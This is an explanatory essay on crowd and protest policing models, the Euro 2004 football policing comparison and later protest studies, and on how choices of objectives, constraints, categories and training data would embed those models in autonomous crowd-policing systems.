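# Value specification for autonomous systems used in crowd and protest policing

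## Policing models, crowd-control weapons and delegated decisions

Some police forces have refused to speak to protest organisers and broken up marches with batons and gas, while others have spent weeks agreeing a route with them. Police now also bring cameras, image-recognition software, drones and weapons that an officer can fire from a distance. Any device that takes over part of an officer's judgement needs instructions about what counts as a good outcome, what counts as a threat and when force is allowed. Choosing those instructions is called value specification. Together, the instructions amount to a theory of how to police a protest, even if the designers did not intend one.

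### Six bottles and five decisions

Suppose 5,000 people are marching peacefully past a finance ministry, and the organisers have a permit. Near the front, six people start throwing bottles at a line of police. A street camera feeds video to a system that has to classify the crowd, recommend an action to the commander and, if it was built to do so, carry out that action.

That job contains five decisions, and a police force can hand any of them to a machine while keeping the others.

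The first decision is what to sense and record. A camera that picks up bottles in flight may also pick up an officer's shove half a minute earlier, or a steward dragging one of the throwers back by the sleeve, depending on what someone set it to look for. The second decision is whether to label six people, the two hundred standing around them, or the whole march as a threat. The third is which response to recommend, such as doing nothing, phoning the organisers, pulling the officers back ten metres, sending in an arrest team, ordering everyone to leave, or firing tear gas. If the choice is force, someone or something has to aim it at a person or a patch of street. The last decision is whether to release it now or not at all.

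Early decisions influence later ones. A commander who reads "violent crowd, 5,000" on a screen and has ten seconds to approve the use of gas formally makes the decision on force, but bases it on a label produced by software.

Police have been delegating the early steps to software for some time. *Strategic Incapacitation and the Policing of Occupy Wall Street* (Gillham, Edwards and Noakes, 2013) describes a surveillance centre in lower Manhattan that received images from more than 2,000 cameras. Its software could measure how long a group of people had stood still on a street corner and alert an analyst. The software did the sensing and some initial labelling, and analysts and officers decided everything that followed. In 2011, Occupy protesters camped for two months in a small park nearby. Gillham and colleagues think police probably sent footage of the camp to the centre, but could not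 confirm it. An alert rule that somebody may have written to detect bombers would also flag a sit-in, because the protesters stay in one place.

### Weapons, and who fires them

A less-lethal weapon is meant to stop or disperse people with a lower risk of death than a firearm. Examples include tear gas, pepper spray, rubber bullets, stun guns and concussion grenades. In a chapter of *The Policing of Transnational Protest* (della Porta, Peterson and Reiter, 2006), the sociologists John Noakes and Patrick Gillham describe a type of rubber bullet that officers are supposed to fire at the ground, so that it bounces into shins and thighs and leaves a painful welt. The same bullet can kill if it strikes someone's head, so the danger depends a good deal on how it is aimed.

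Some less-lethal weapons are area weapons, which affect everyone in a place. Tear gas is the usual example. In the scene above, gas would reach the six throwers and several hundred other people, including the steward, even if the software had labelled the six precisely.

Two further terms describe who makes the final decisions about using force. A human operator aims and fires a remotely controlled weapon from a distance. A fully autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects people and applies force to them without further human decision. The same drone with a gas launcher is remotely controlled if an officer chooses where to fire and triggers the launcher, and fully autonomous if its software does both. There is no known case of police using a fully autonomous weapon on a protest.

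### From escalated force to negotiated management

A policing model is a consistent set of aims, assumptions about crowds and preferred tactics that guides how police handle an assembly. Sociologists derived the best-known models from American practice. Clark McPhail, John McCarthy and David Schweingruber distinguished escalated force from negotiated management. Their working paper *The Policing of Mass Demonstration in Contemporary Democracies* (1997) covers the United States from the 1960s to the 1990s.

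Escalated force was standard in the United States until about 1970. Police seldom talked to organisers, enforced petty laws to harass them, and met disorder with increasingly harsh force until the demonstration stopped. According to Soule and Davenport, officers could gas, beat, arrest and even kill protesters with little fear of being held to account. Gillham and colleagues attribute these tactics to the state's belief that protest was not a legitimate form of political expression. A commander following this model who saw the six bottles would clear the street.

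That response looks sensible on an old view of crowds, which has two versions. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer whose book on crowds appeared in 1895, held that people in a crowd lose their reason and restraint, and that moods spread between them like an infection. If he was right, six bottles are the first sign of disorder that will spread through all 5,000. The second version, the agitator view, holds that most people in a crowd are harmless but gullible, and that a few troublemakers lead them astray. It implies that police should remove the leaders, preferably before they reach the crowd.

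By the end of the 1960s, escalated force was failing to control protests. Noakes and Gillham write that arrests and beatings became the focus of the crowd's anger, which put officers at more risk and made the disruption worse. Public commissions, including the Kerner Commission on the riots of 1967, criticised the police, and courts widened the right to protest.

Its successor, negotiated management, starts from the opposite premise, that protest is legitimate and that part of the job of the police is to protect it. The permit application is the centre of the method. It gives the police information and gives both sides a reason to meet, and at the meeting they settle the route, the timing and sometimes even how a planned act of civil disobedience will end in arrests. Police put up with some disruption, overlook minor offences and keep force for last. Many departments came to regard having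 to use force at a protest as a failure. The trend shows up in numbers too. Soule and McCarthy (2012) analysed 15,965 American protests between 1960 and 1995 and confirmed an absolute decline in the more repressive forms of policing. (Their data stop four years before the event that put the model in trouble.)

The commander's first move in the bottle scene would then be to phone an organiser, which works only if the two have dealt with each other before. "You've got to till the soil before you can grow the beans," the police monitor James Ginger told The Marshall Project for *Why So Many Police Are Handling the Protests Wrong* (2020). A camera system has no record of that history unless somebody enters it. The bargain also favours the police, who keep the right to decide on the spot whether an activity breaks the agreement or threatens public order, as Mattias Wahlström and Mikael Oskarsson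 point out in another chapter of the della Porta volume. Police who let software label threats give up a good part of that right.

### Strategic incapacitation

In November 1999 activists in Seattle chained themselves together across downtown intersections and forced the World Trade Organization to cancel the opening day of its conference. They worked in small groups and decided by consensus. They refused to reveal their plans or bargain away their right to disrupt the meeting, so negotiated management did not work with them. After similar protests the following April, a Washington police negotiator complained that talks with the cooperative groups had tied up his commanders for three hours while others were out "running amuck".

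Noakes and Gillham studied the policing of Seattle, those Washington protests and the August 2000 Republican convention in Philadelphia, and called the pattern they found strategic incapacitation. Police sort protesters by expected risk. They still use negotiated management with those who cooperate and use familiar tactics ("contained" protesters), but try to keep the others ("transgressive" protesters) from acting at all. Gillham (2011), in *Securitizing America*, lists three means: surveillance and information sharing to assess risk; pre-emptive arrests and less-lethal weapons to disable people who disrupt or might do so; and extensive control of space. He adds that the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 sped up the adoption of strategic incapacitation.

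The idea came from criminology. From the 1970s on, people in American criminal justice lost faith in reforming offenders and turned to managing groups by the danger they posed, an outlook scholars call the new penology. Applying it to protests changes the purpose of an arrest. On the night before the Washington meetings, police arrested more than 600 people on a single block for marching without a permit, though they had allowed other such marches on previous days. They held many of them for 23 hours, until most of the first day's demonstrations were over. In Philadelphia, police raided a building where activists were making giant puppets and arrested all 75 people inside. The 400 or so arrests in that city led to 24 convictions, all for misdemeanours. Noakes and Gillham conclude that the police wanted these people off the street for a day or two and cared little about punishing them.

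The agitator theory shows in how police sort protesters. Scholars cited by Noakes and Gillham found that police were much less tolerant of protesters they considered "bad": outsiders, professionals, people with abstract causes, and the young, whom officers thought ill-informed and easy to manipulate. Police can also treat a tactic, or a place at a certain hour, as dangerous. At the Occupy protests, they kept "soft zones" next to the areas they had sealed off. Gillham and colleagues observe that anyone who walked into one, even a bystander or journalist, in effect counted as a transgressive protester, a rule that would be very easy to program.

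### Miami, November 2003

The best-known American example is the policing of the Free Trade Area of the Americas talks in Miami, where ministers from 34 countries met. More than ten thousand union members marched on 20 November, and the police had about 2,500 officers there, according to Democracy Now!'s *Mayhem in Miami* (2003). Officers made all five decisions themselves, watching the crowd, judging it, choosing the response, aiming and firing.

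Citing witnesses, medical staff and video footage, Amnesty International (2003) wrote to the governor of Florida that police had reportedly used rubber bullets, batons, pepper spray, tear gas, concussion grenades, beanbag rounds and stun guns, often without warning or without giving people time to disperse. One witness said police fired on a crowd shortly after telling people they could stay as long as they remained peaceful. Police appeared to have used rubber bullets as a first resort in many instances. They detained around 250 people over two days, most on minor charges such as disobeying an order to disperse. Amnesty also thought the tactics might have made the situation worse.

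Amnesty had a stake in the matter, since police had obstructed a rally by its local branch, and officials disputed its account of the day. In the Miami Herald's *Panel examines weapons police used in protests* (2004), police chief John Timoney called the use of the weapons restrained and targeted. Some demonstrators had thrown objects at officers. A county review panel took a position between the two, though closer to Amnesty's. The Associated Press reported in *Panel* (2004) that the panel's draft condemned "unrestrained and disproportionate use of force" by some officers but found that the vast majority of county officers had behaved professionally under trying circumstances. The county police rejected the draft. Their attorney told Henderson (2004), for *Police deny FTAA report*, that officers had dealt with all problems appropriately as they arose.

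Amnesty's Miami branch had a permit for its rally and expected 300 people, but only 15 got through. The ACLU of Florida (2009) announced a settlement in which city and county officials acknowledged that their overwhelming police presence had prevented the group from protesting.

Miami fits strategic incapacitation in its control of space, its arrests and its heavy use of less-lethal weapons. It fits less well on selection, because Noakes and Gillham describe a model in which police pick out the dangerous few, while many of the witnesses' accounts describe force against anyone who was downtown. That looks more like escalated force with newer equipment, though one could reply that the police selected by place and date instead of by person. Either way, Miami should not stand for all American protest policing since then. In *The Command and Control and Miami Models* (2008), Alex Vitale examined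 six demonstrations at the 2004 Republican convention, found that New York police handled each one differently, and argued that the Miami approach had not become the universal norm.

### The social identity account and facilitation

Escalated force and strategic incapacitation both assume that the danger is already in the crowd, or in some of its members, when the police arrive. The British psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury disagree. Their social identity account holds that people in a crowd act on a shared identity, and that the way police treat them can turn that identity towards or against conflict.

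Reicher studied the 1980 riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol and found that the crowd's actions had limits. People attacked the police but largely left homes alone and did not chase officers beyond the edge of the neighbourhood. Mindless contagion would not explain why they stopped there. Reicher argued that the rioters were acting as residents of St Pauls, with a shared idea of who belonged there.

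The later work explains how such an identity changes in the course of a day. The 5,000 marchers in the example start as several groups: trade unionists, students, families, and six people who came for a fight and whom the rest think foolish. The police see one crowd and push everybody back or fire gas. The same officers have now treated the families and the six in the same way, and the families feel that this treatment is unjust. They begin to think of everyone on their side of the police line as "we". Within half an hour, resistance that seemed foolish to them seems like self-defence, and with so many people on the same side it also seems possible. The six gain supporters, and the officers conclude that the crowd was hostile all along. If the police instead visibly deal with the six alone and help the others on their way, the others have reason to restrain the six themselves.

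If this account is right, the label in the second of the five decisions is partly self-fulfilling. A system that labels the whole march violent, and triggers a response to all of it, may produce the evidence that confirms its label. The best-known empirical test of the account was at the Euro 2004 football tournament.

The facilitation model follows from it. Police aim to let a lawful protest happen, keep talking to the crowd throughout, and direct any force at individuals. The model has much in common with negotiated management and differs mostly in what happens after the march sets off. Officers keep explaining themselves to ordinary participants, whether or not the crowd has a leader, and weigh each intervention by how the people nearby will understand it. In Britain, the police inspectorate pressed forces to move towards this model after the G20 protests in London in 2009.

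Ottawa came close to it earlier. Mike King and David Waddington, also writing in the della Porta volume, describe how the city's police prepared for protests during the G8 summit of June 2002. Liaison officers met protest groups beforehand, and riot units waited in buses, out of view. A planning document reminded officers to consider how an arrest might affect the wider crowd, and when activists occupied an empty building, the police let them stay for the time being. Two days of marches, with up to 5,000 people, ended with five arrests and one injury. King and Waddington call the approach "superficially soft hat". The police also tracked every bus to Ottawa from its city of origin, photographed passengers as they got off and put plainclothes officers into the crowd, and independent observers reported that the constant filming "provoked and intimidated". Officers told King and Waddington that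 heavy rain and the well-advertised surveillance had kept numbers down, and admitted that events might have gone differently with a bigger crowd.

*Police violence at antifracking protests*, an article from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, uses the policing of a protest camp at Barton Moss in England to argue that the British police response to protest has changed very little, despite the talk of negotiation and facilitation. If a force adopts one model on paper but practises another, software trained on what the force does will learn the model it practises.

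| Model | Origin | Aim | Picture of the crowd | View of disruption | When police use force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated force | Standard US practice until about 1970 | End disorder, if need be by ending the protest | Irrational, or in the hands of agitators | Intolerable, even when minor | Early, and harder until people leave |
| Negotiated management | US, 1970s to 1990s, after criticism from commissions and courts | Protect the right to protest and limit disorder by prior agreement | Citizens, with organisers who can make a deal | A normal cost of protest, within agreed bounds | As a last resort |
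| Strategic incapacitation | US, after Seattle in 1999; spread faster after September 2001 | Prevent disruption by disabling people judged dangerous | A mixture of safe and risky people whom police can sort | Acceptable from cooperative groups, much less so from others | Whenever it removes or disables risky protesters, sometimes before any offence |
| Facilitation | Social identity research; British reforms after 2009 | Let the lawful protest happen | Several groups whose loyalties depend partly on police treatment | Acceptable where it is part of a lawful protest | Late, and against individuals |

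### What a designer has to fill in

To turn any of the four models in the table into a working system, a designer has to make at least four decisions.

The objective is the quantity that the system is built to maximize or minimize. For the bottle scene, it might be the number of objects thrown in the next ten minutes, the time until the road reopens, or the number of people who finish the march unhurt. These objectives can favor different actions. Gas does well on the second and badly on the third. If a designer combines several quantities, each needs a weight, and the weights set how many minutes of blocked traffic count as much as one injury. Any system that trades one against the other contains that number, though few police chiefs would want to state it in public.

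A constraint is a limit that the system may not cross, however much crossing it would improve the objective. "No gas without an audible warning and five minutes to leave" is a constraint. It differs from a penalty in the objective, which a large enough gain can outweigh. The distinction separates two of the models quite neatly: negotiated management treats the rule that force comes last as a constraint, whereas strategic incapacitation treats force as one instrument among several, to use when it pays. (Human rights law has its own limits, necessity and proportionality, which are much harder to turn into code than a five-minute timer.)

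A system can only sort what it senses into the categories it has been given. If those are "peaceful crowd" and "violent crowd", six thrown bottles will reclassify all 5,000 people as violent, and the designer will have built in Le Bon's view of crowds, even if unknowingly. Missing categories matter too. A doctor in Miami told Amnesty International that police had shot him in the arm and the leg while he was treating the injured and clearly displaying a red cross. A human officer can at least recognise that symbol, but a system with no category for medics could not take it into account.

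Training data are the past examples from which a system learns to assign the categories. Arrest records are an obvious source because police have so many of them. But only 24 of the 400 arrests in Philadelphia in August 2000 led to a conviction, so a system trained on them to recognise dangerous protesters would instead learn to recognise the people police had wanted out of the way. It would reproduce strategic incapacitation even though nobody had explicitly programmed it to do so.

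A system that acts on an objective gives zero weight to anything the objective omits, unless a constraint protects it. This matters because designers who want to avoid political questions may leave out contested values and count only what everybody agrees is bad, such as thrown bottles, injuries and broken windows. Amnesty's rally in Miami had a permit and an expected attendance of 300, but only 15 people arrived. Disorder is unlikely at a rally that small, so a system that counted only disorder would rate it a success and ignore the 285 people who never got there.

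## Two police forces and one set of football fans: Euro 2004

If the social identity account is right, the same people should behave differently under different policing. Protests seldom allow a test of this, because there is usually one crowd and one police force. The European football championship in Portugal in June 2004 came closer to a test, because two national forces policed England fans, who had a long record of rioting abroad. The Polícia de Segurança Pública (PSP) polices Portugal's cities, including every city where England played. The Guarda Nacional Republicana (GNR), a gendarmerie, polices the countryside and small towns, including Albufeira, a southern resort popular with the fans. There was no major disorder involving England fans in the PSP's cities, while Albufeira had riots on two consecutive nights. In both places human officers made all five decisions, from watching the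 crowd to releasing force.

### Eindhoven and Charleroi, 2000

The PSP's plan came out of the previous championship, which Belgium and the Netherlands hosted together. England played first in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. More than 15,000 fans travelled there, over 100 of them known hooligans according to Dutch and British police, and England lost 3–2 after leading 2–0. Pearson and Stott (2022), in *A New Agenda for Football Crowd Management*, describe the Dutch approach. Officers in ordinary uniform walked among the fans in pairs, gave directions and had a word with anyone who went too far, while riot units waited out of sight. Police arrested six England fans, none of them for violence. (News outlets also credited the cannabis, the weak beer, and a theory that the hooligans were saving themselves for Germany.)

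The Germany match took place five days later in Charleroi, Belgium. Riot squads stood apart from the crowd in the main square, and police parked two water cannon in full view before any violence had occurred. In the afternoon, some English and German fans fought and threw plastic chairs. Police fired a water cannon in a wide arc at the entire crowd, and people threw many more chairs after the first burst than before it. Police then cleared the square with baton charges.

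As in Philadelphia, arrest totals are a poor measure of disorder. Police arrested 965 England fans during the tournament, nearly all of them in Belgium. British police had identified only 30 of the 965 as hooligans, and prosecutors charged one. The size of the Charleroi riot is also disputed. *Forebyggelse af fodboldoptøjer* (Rasmussen and Havelund, 2007), a Danish review of research on preventing football riots, quotes a report in The Independent that the fighting between fans in the square lasted about 60 seconds. It also quotes a Belgian police admission that officers were taking people off the streets "to see if they were causing trouble".

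A better measure needs observers to record what happens in the street. Otto Adang of the Dutch police academy describes in *International police co-operation around football matches* how his team did this in every host city in 2000. Every 15 minutes or so, at places where fans gathered, the observers recorded the numbers of fans and officers, the uniforms, the contact between the two groups and any disorder. The data showed two styles of policing. "High-profile" cities, all in French-speaking Belgium or Brussels, had about three times as many visible officers as the other cities, and more riot gear and vehicles, but no more contact between officers and fans.

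*Football Banning Orders, Proportionality, and Public Order Policing* (Stott and Pearson, 2006) summarises the results. The authorities had rated each match for risk beforehand. High-profile policing used three times as many visible police as low-profile policing. At lower-risk matches, observers saw about twice as much disorder under high-profile policing, the highest level of the tournament. At higher-risk matches, the policing style made no significant difference to disorder. Only three cities used high-profile policing, so local differences could explain part of the gap.

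Clifford Stott had also surveyed Belgian gendarmes for *Police expectations and the control of English soccer fans at "Euro 2000"* (2003). According to the Danish review, before the England fans arrived, the gendarmes expected up to half of them to be hooligans and two thirds to join in violence at some point.

### The PSP's four levels

The British Home Office wanted no repeat in Portugal and paid for Stott, Adang and others to study the policing of English fans abroad. They observed 34 matches in nine countries and wrote up a model of good practice, which they offered to police forces across the European Union. Several PSP commanders had watched the Dutch police work in 2000 and already wanted to copy them, though some of their superiors were less convinced. The GNR made little use of the advice and planned to rely on intervention squads trained and equipped for riots.

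The PSP's plan had four levels:

1. Officers in standard uniform, with baseball caps and fluorescent tabards, patrol among the fans, help them and explain what the police will not tolerate. Plain-clothes teams look out for trouble.
2. Larger squads arrive, still in standard uniform but carrying helmets. They try talking first, then low-level force such as pushing.
3. The same officers put on their helmets and draw their batons.
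4. Riot police with shields, padding and water cannon step in. Until then they stay hidden.

This is close to the facilitation model, with considerable force in reserve. The low levels are practical as well as friendly. Officers who have been talking to a crowd for three hours know who threw a bottle, so if they call in a squad, they can direct it to the right person. The squad then withdraws and policing returns to level one.

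At the tournament, the researchers repeated the Euro 2000 method. The dataset record, *Crowd Dynamics, Policing and Hooliganism at Euro 2004*, lists four observers at each match and a sample about every 15 minutes. Pearson and Stott report 1,896 samples from 14 matches. Uniformed officers were visible in just over half, and observers recorded disorder in under 1%, compared with 10% at Euro 2000. *Tackling football hooliganism* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2008) combined these observations with a survey of England fans and attributed the calm "in large part" to the style of policing in the host cities.

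### Three evenings in Rossio Square

*Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2006) describes three incidents in Lisbon's Rossio Square in which someone tried to start disorder. These incidents address the possibility that a low rate of disorder could mean only that nobody tried to start any.

On 12 June, the night before England's first match, 400 to 500 fans, many of them drunk, spilled onto the road and blocked traffic. About 15 officers were visible. They left, came back with helmets on their belts, formed a line and pushed the crowd off the road. Some fans threw plastic glasses. Officers arrested between two and four people. Others threw things at the arresting officers, and a squad in protective gear came to help. Then 15 to 30 fans advanced on the police line. One England fan ran out of the crowd, faced them and shouted, "We're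 English, where's your pride?" The group stopped and soon moved off into a side street. The police then withdrew some officers.

Nine days later about 75 young Croatian fans entered the square, covered their faces and collected bottles. Some of the England fans outside a café began preparing for a fight. After ten minutes one of them, who described himself and his friends as hooligans, asked a police officer to move the Croatians. He told a researcher that if a fight started, everyone would join in and England would get the blame. The Croatians dispersed shortly afterwards.

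The third incident followed England's defeat by Portugal on 24 June. When a Portuguese fan tried to pull down an English flag, about ten England fans attacked him with missiles and then fled into a café, chased by a large group of Portuguese fans. Around 30 officers without riot gear surrounded the café, faced outwards with their batons sheathed, and later drove the England fans away in unmarked cars. Ten minutes later, some of the attackers were sitting quietly at another café while other England fans around them sang with the Portuguese.

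On the first of these evenings, the PSP used force on a few people whom other fans had just seen misbehaving.

### Two nights in Albufeira

The first riot began in the early hours of 15 June on a street of bars. The GNR said fans had attacked a few officers who were passing through the crowd to reach an incident. A doorman said police had ordered his bar to close, which pushed the customers onto the road. Fights with intervention squads followed, and police arrested 14 people, 12 of them England fans.

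The next night, about 400 England fans were at the same spot by 2 a.m. Twelve officers from an intervention squad, without protective gear, stood watching in two groups. Some fans attacked four men who were filming them, and about 20 then used chairs and tables to attack a bar. Officers charged the attackers with batons. Most of the other fans moved away, and several cursed the attackers for starting trouble. An officer then knocked one of these critics to the ground. Officers hit more people in the same group with batons, somebody threw a plastic chair, and the police charged the whole crowd. Half an hour later, when the street had calmed down, about 20 officers in full gear walked to a junction and struck fans who were standing around, injuring several. As the fans scattered, many turned round to throw things.

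### How the conflict spreads, and how it stops

Stott and colleagues explain the second night in Albufeira by the same chain of events as in the example of the 5,000 marchers.

It starts when police use force without distinguishing between people. They hit the man who cursed the attackers with batons, just as they hit the attackers. People who had nothing in common with the chair-throwers except their nationality then share a grievance with them. A father of four told a television crew that he was sober, that he had only been looking for a drink, and that the riot police were the ones causing the trouble.

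Next, ordinary fans begin to side with those who fight the police. One man said he had thrown his glass and shoved a table at the officers just to get away from a charge. Those who fight also gain influence within the crowd. In Albufeira, the person urging others to stand together was one of those who had attacked the bar, while the many fans who disapproved grumbled but did nothing. Finally, the police see the hostile crowd they expected and send in more officers.

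These effects can also carry over from one night to the next. After the first riot, a rumour spread that police had beaten an England fan to death, and one fan wrote that the rumour made more people want a night out on the strip.

The reverse path starts from the same expectations. Before the tournament, fans wrote that they feared police would use their batons as soon as anyone sang. In Lisbon they found that they could sing, drink and fill the square. One fan admired how officers dealt with footballs. They waited until a ball came to them, put it in the car and drove off. Because fans regarded such policing as fair, they had something to lose if anyone started a fight. The man who shouted about pride could therefore expect support from the people behind him.

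The evidence for the chain is uneven. Observers saw the baton blows and the missiles, but the evidence for changes in identity comes from remarks overheard in the street, conversations with about 74 fans, 102 web questionnaires and 14 email replies. Stott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody followed the same fans through the tournament and that their data from Lisbon were much fuller than their data from Albufeira.

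### Doubts about the comparison

Nobody assigned the two forces at random. The GNR policed a strip of bars at two in the morning, with cars trying to get through, while the PSP policed a large city square. The settings overlap, since drunken fans also blocked a road late at night in Lisbon, but they are not closely matched. The theory also does little to explain how the violence started. On the second night in Albufeira, fans attacked a bar before the police did anything, and on the first night, if the GNR is right, they attacked officers. The policing might explain how a fight involving 20 people spread to hundreds, but the researchers were not there for the first riot.

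The labels can also mislead, because the "high-profile" force was no more numerous at the outset. Lisbon had about 15 visible officers for 400 to 500 fans on 12 June, and Albufeira had 12 for about 400. The two forces differed in the kind of unit they sent, how much they talked to people and whom they hit. Kevin Miles of the Football Supporters Association, whom Rasmussen and Havelund quote, called the Dutch approach in 2000 "high-profile, low-friction", which may be a better name for the PSP's approach. The PSP's policy also differed from leaving a crowd alone, which Miles complained the Belgian police had done until it was too late.

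Stott and colleagues say they have no evidence that different fans chose the beach, and no reason to assume it. Some of the men they interviewed in Lisbon had been in Albufeira during the first riot and were enjoying themselves peacefully a few days later. Pearson and Stott describe a similar case from the 1998 World Cup in France, where England fans rioted in Marseille after local youths attacked them and police used tear gas indiscriminately. Largely the same fans then went to Toulouse, drank about as much and caused no major incident.

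British officials preferred to credit football banning orders, which courts can use to stop suspected hooligans from travelling. The number of orders had risen steeply since 2000, and 2,403 were in force during Euro 2004. They could account for some of the fall in disorder between the two tournaments, and Stott and Pearson accept that they may have helped. But they cannot easily explain why Lisbon stayed calm while there were riots in Albufeira, since the same orders covered both. Differences between the two places cannot explain the fall since 2000. Policing is the stronger explanation because it fits both comparisons, although each comparison is weak evidence alone.

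The researchers were also judging their own advice. Times Higher Education (2004) reported, as Stott flew out to study the tournament, that he had advised the Portuguese police on keeping the crowds in order. Adang had advised them too, though the Netherlands Police Academy calls his study of the tournament independent. Their main safeguard was to require at least two independent sources, such as police, consular staff or television footage, for each event in the narrative, and to name the source when they had only one. This rule guards against errors in the sequence of events more than errors in interpretation.

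Later work supports the same conclusion but comes largely from the same researchers. *Policing football crowds in England and Wales* (Stott, Livingstone and Hoggett, 2008) applied the approach to domestic matches. *Study identifies best approach to policing football matches* (2011) reports on research, also led by Stott, that observed fans of Cardiff City, a club with a history of hooliganism, for three years. It found that dialogue and facilitation could reduce disorder where deterrence and force did not. An article in The Psychologist on the violence in Marseille at Euro 2016 again blames "old school" police tactics, but adds that the arrival of other groups complicated matters. An independent test of the model would be more useful than another study by its designers.

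Football fans also want different things from protesters. Fans come to watch a match, and the police can give them nearly everything they want by letting them sing, whereas people who come to shut down a summit want something the police exist to prevent. But Adang, who observed 60 football matches and 77 protests in the Netherlands, reports in *Initiation and Escalation of Collective Violence* that relatively few people at either kind of event committed violence, even when it escalated badly. Selective force is therefore sensible in principle at both, but studies of protests would have to show whether it calms a political crowd.

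### Risk that depends on the response

Pearson and Stott recommend that police stop treating risk as a fixed property of a match. What people do to each other on the day can keep a match rated high-risk safe or turn one rated low-risk into a riot. *Enabling an evidence based approach to policing football in the UK* also recommends that forces rely less on fixed categories of risk. The same problem is more acute for designers of software that scores crowds for danger.

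Let d(x, a) be the probability of disorder when police take action a towards a crowd of type x. Software that learns from past events, with no record of what the police did, estimates an average:

r(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) · d(x, a)

Here π(a | x) is the share of past encounters with that type of crowd in which police took action a. The score r(x) therefore mixes the crowd's behaviour with the habits of the police.

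In an invented example, two countries' fans each have a 4% chance of disorder under low-profile policing and an 8% chance under high-profile policing, the same two-to-one ratio that observers found at the lower-risk matches of Euro 2000. Police have sent riot squads to nine in ten of the first country's matches and one in ten of the second's. The software scores the first group at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6% and the second at 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4%. It rates the first group as nearly twice as dangerous only because police treated the two groups differently. If a commander responds to the 7.6% score by sending riot squads to every match, disorder follows in 8% of cases and the software looks accurate.

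The remedy is to estimate d(x, a) separately for each action the police could take. That requires records of the alternatives, and a force that has always met England fans with riot squads has none. Where records do exist, officers may have chosen the tougher response because of something they saw that the data don't include, which is the same difficulty as in comparing Lisbon with Albufeira. The designer also has to decide how far ahead the objective should count disorder. If it counted only the next ten minutes, it would leave out the second night in Albufeira.

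## Street protests: when police tactics raise or lower violence

Studies of football crowds are weak evidence for how to police political protests. Researchers have looked for the same pattern at political protests using surveys, visual records, daily counts of demonstrations and a march in virtual reality. At all the real protests in this section, human officers made all five decisions. Only the researchers used software, for tasks such as searching event descriptions for mentions of rubber bullets.

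### Fair treatment and support for violence

Police who line up in helmets usually rely on deterrence, the idea that people will comply if defiance looks risky enough. But according to the theory of procedural justice, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, people obey an authority largely because they think it treats them fairly. On this theory, a show of force that looks unfair can produce the defiance that police hoped to prevent.

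*Attitudes among occupy dc participants about the use of violence against police* (2018), by the criminologist Edward Maguire and colleagues, surveyed 136 participants in Occupy DC, the Washington branch of the Occupy movement. A "non-trivial subset" embraced violence against police, and participants who believed police treated protesters unfairly were more likely to support it. The survey can't show which attitude came first, because someone who already hated the police may see an ordinary order to move along as unjust. People may also approve of violence on a questionnaire without ever committing it.

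*The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence* (2025) tracks the same people in Chile from 2016 to 2019, a period that ends with the mass protests known as the Social Outbreak. As people's trust in political institutions fell, they became less accepting of police violence and more tolerant of violence by protesters. One of the study's methods compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so a lifelong dislike of authority cannot explain the result. The upheaval of 2019 could still explain it, if it both lowered trust and changed attitudes toward violence. Either way, some of the anger in a crowd predates the actions of the officers policing it.

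The sociologist Anne Nassauer studied people's actions rather than their thoughts. For *Effective crowd policing* (2015), she compared 30 peaceful and violent protests in the United States and Germany, using visual material and more than 1,000 documents to reconstruct them. In *The Police's Fault?*, a book chapter, she argues that no police strategy causes violence by itself. Police often fail to carry out their announced strategy, and a soft strategy can favour escalation in the wrong situation. She gives more weight to events during the protest, including police mismanagement and one side moving into space the other considers its own.

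If she is right, software that has data only on whether a force has adopted a "soft" or "hard" strategy lacks the information that matters most. That information may include timing, since Police1, an American trade site, cites research that puts the greatest danger in the first one to three hours. But a comparison of 30 protests, chosen to include both outcomes, can identify sequences that come before violence but not how often those sequences lead to violence. There is little other German research to check it against, because empirical studies there seldom go beyond single cases or short periods (Struck, Wegner and colleagues, 2026).

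### Hong Kong, 2019

Stott, Ho and colleagues apply the social identity account to a protest movement in *Patterns of 'disorder' during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong*, which covers how marches against an extradition bill grew into months of fighting between protesters and police. They disagree with several powerful politicians who blamed agitators and defended paramilitary-style policing as the necessary response.

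They place the turning point at 12 June 2019, when police fired tear gas outside the Legislative Council. Ng Kang-chung of the South China Morning Post quotes Clifford Stott calling it a "pivotal moment of psychological change", after which protesters came to see the police as illegitimate and partisan. On 1 July, protesters occupied the Legislative Council building, and their success encouraged those who favoured radical tactics. In Hong Kong Free Press' *UK expert says Hong Kong police lost credibility during protests* (2020), Stott says the police lost legitimacy unintentionally, through poor coordination and bad decisions by commanders.

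The sequence resembles Albufeira's, but it lasted several months instead of two nights, and police used tear gas instead of baton charges. But 1 July also fits a simpler explanation, that protesters repeat tactics that work. There is also no way to observe how the same protests would have developed under gentler policing. The government's handling of the bill was changing during the same weeks, and it could have radicalised people with or without tear gas.

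Critics also objected to the account's sources. *So you think Hong Kong police create rioters*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, argues that the account closely follows the protest movement's own narrative and fits the city to a theory Stott had already developed for football fans. It also notes that he had resigned from an official inquiry into the unrest in protest at the police complaints council. A friendlier reply, *The 2019 Hong Kong protests*, accepts much of the psychology but argues that it should be set within a longer history. Because of Stott's involvement, Hong Kong does not independently confirm the football findings, though this does not make the account wrong.

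### Why raw comparisons mislead

If protests with riot police turn violent more often than protests without them, the police might be causing the violence, or commanders might be sending riot police where they already expect trouble. Counting alone can't rule out the second possibility, which is called reverse causation.

In a hypothetical set of 100 protests, 20 are tense and 80 are calm. With ordinary officers, half of the tense protests and 5% of the calm ones turn violent. Riot units cut each of these risks by a fifth, and the police send them to 18 of the tense protests and 8 of the calm ones.

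| | Tense protests | Calm protests | Share violent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riot unit sent | 18, of which 40% turn violent | 8, of which 4% turn violent | 29% |
| Ordinary officers only | 2, of which 50% turn violent | 72, of which 5% turn violent | 6% |

Across all protests, those with riot units were more than four times as likely to turn violent, even though the units prevented violence. Comparing tense protests only with other tense protests would show this, if someone had recorded which protests were tense.

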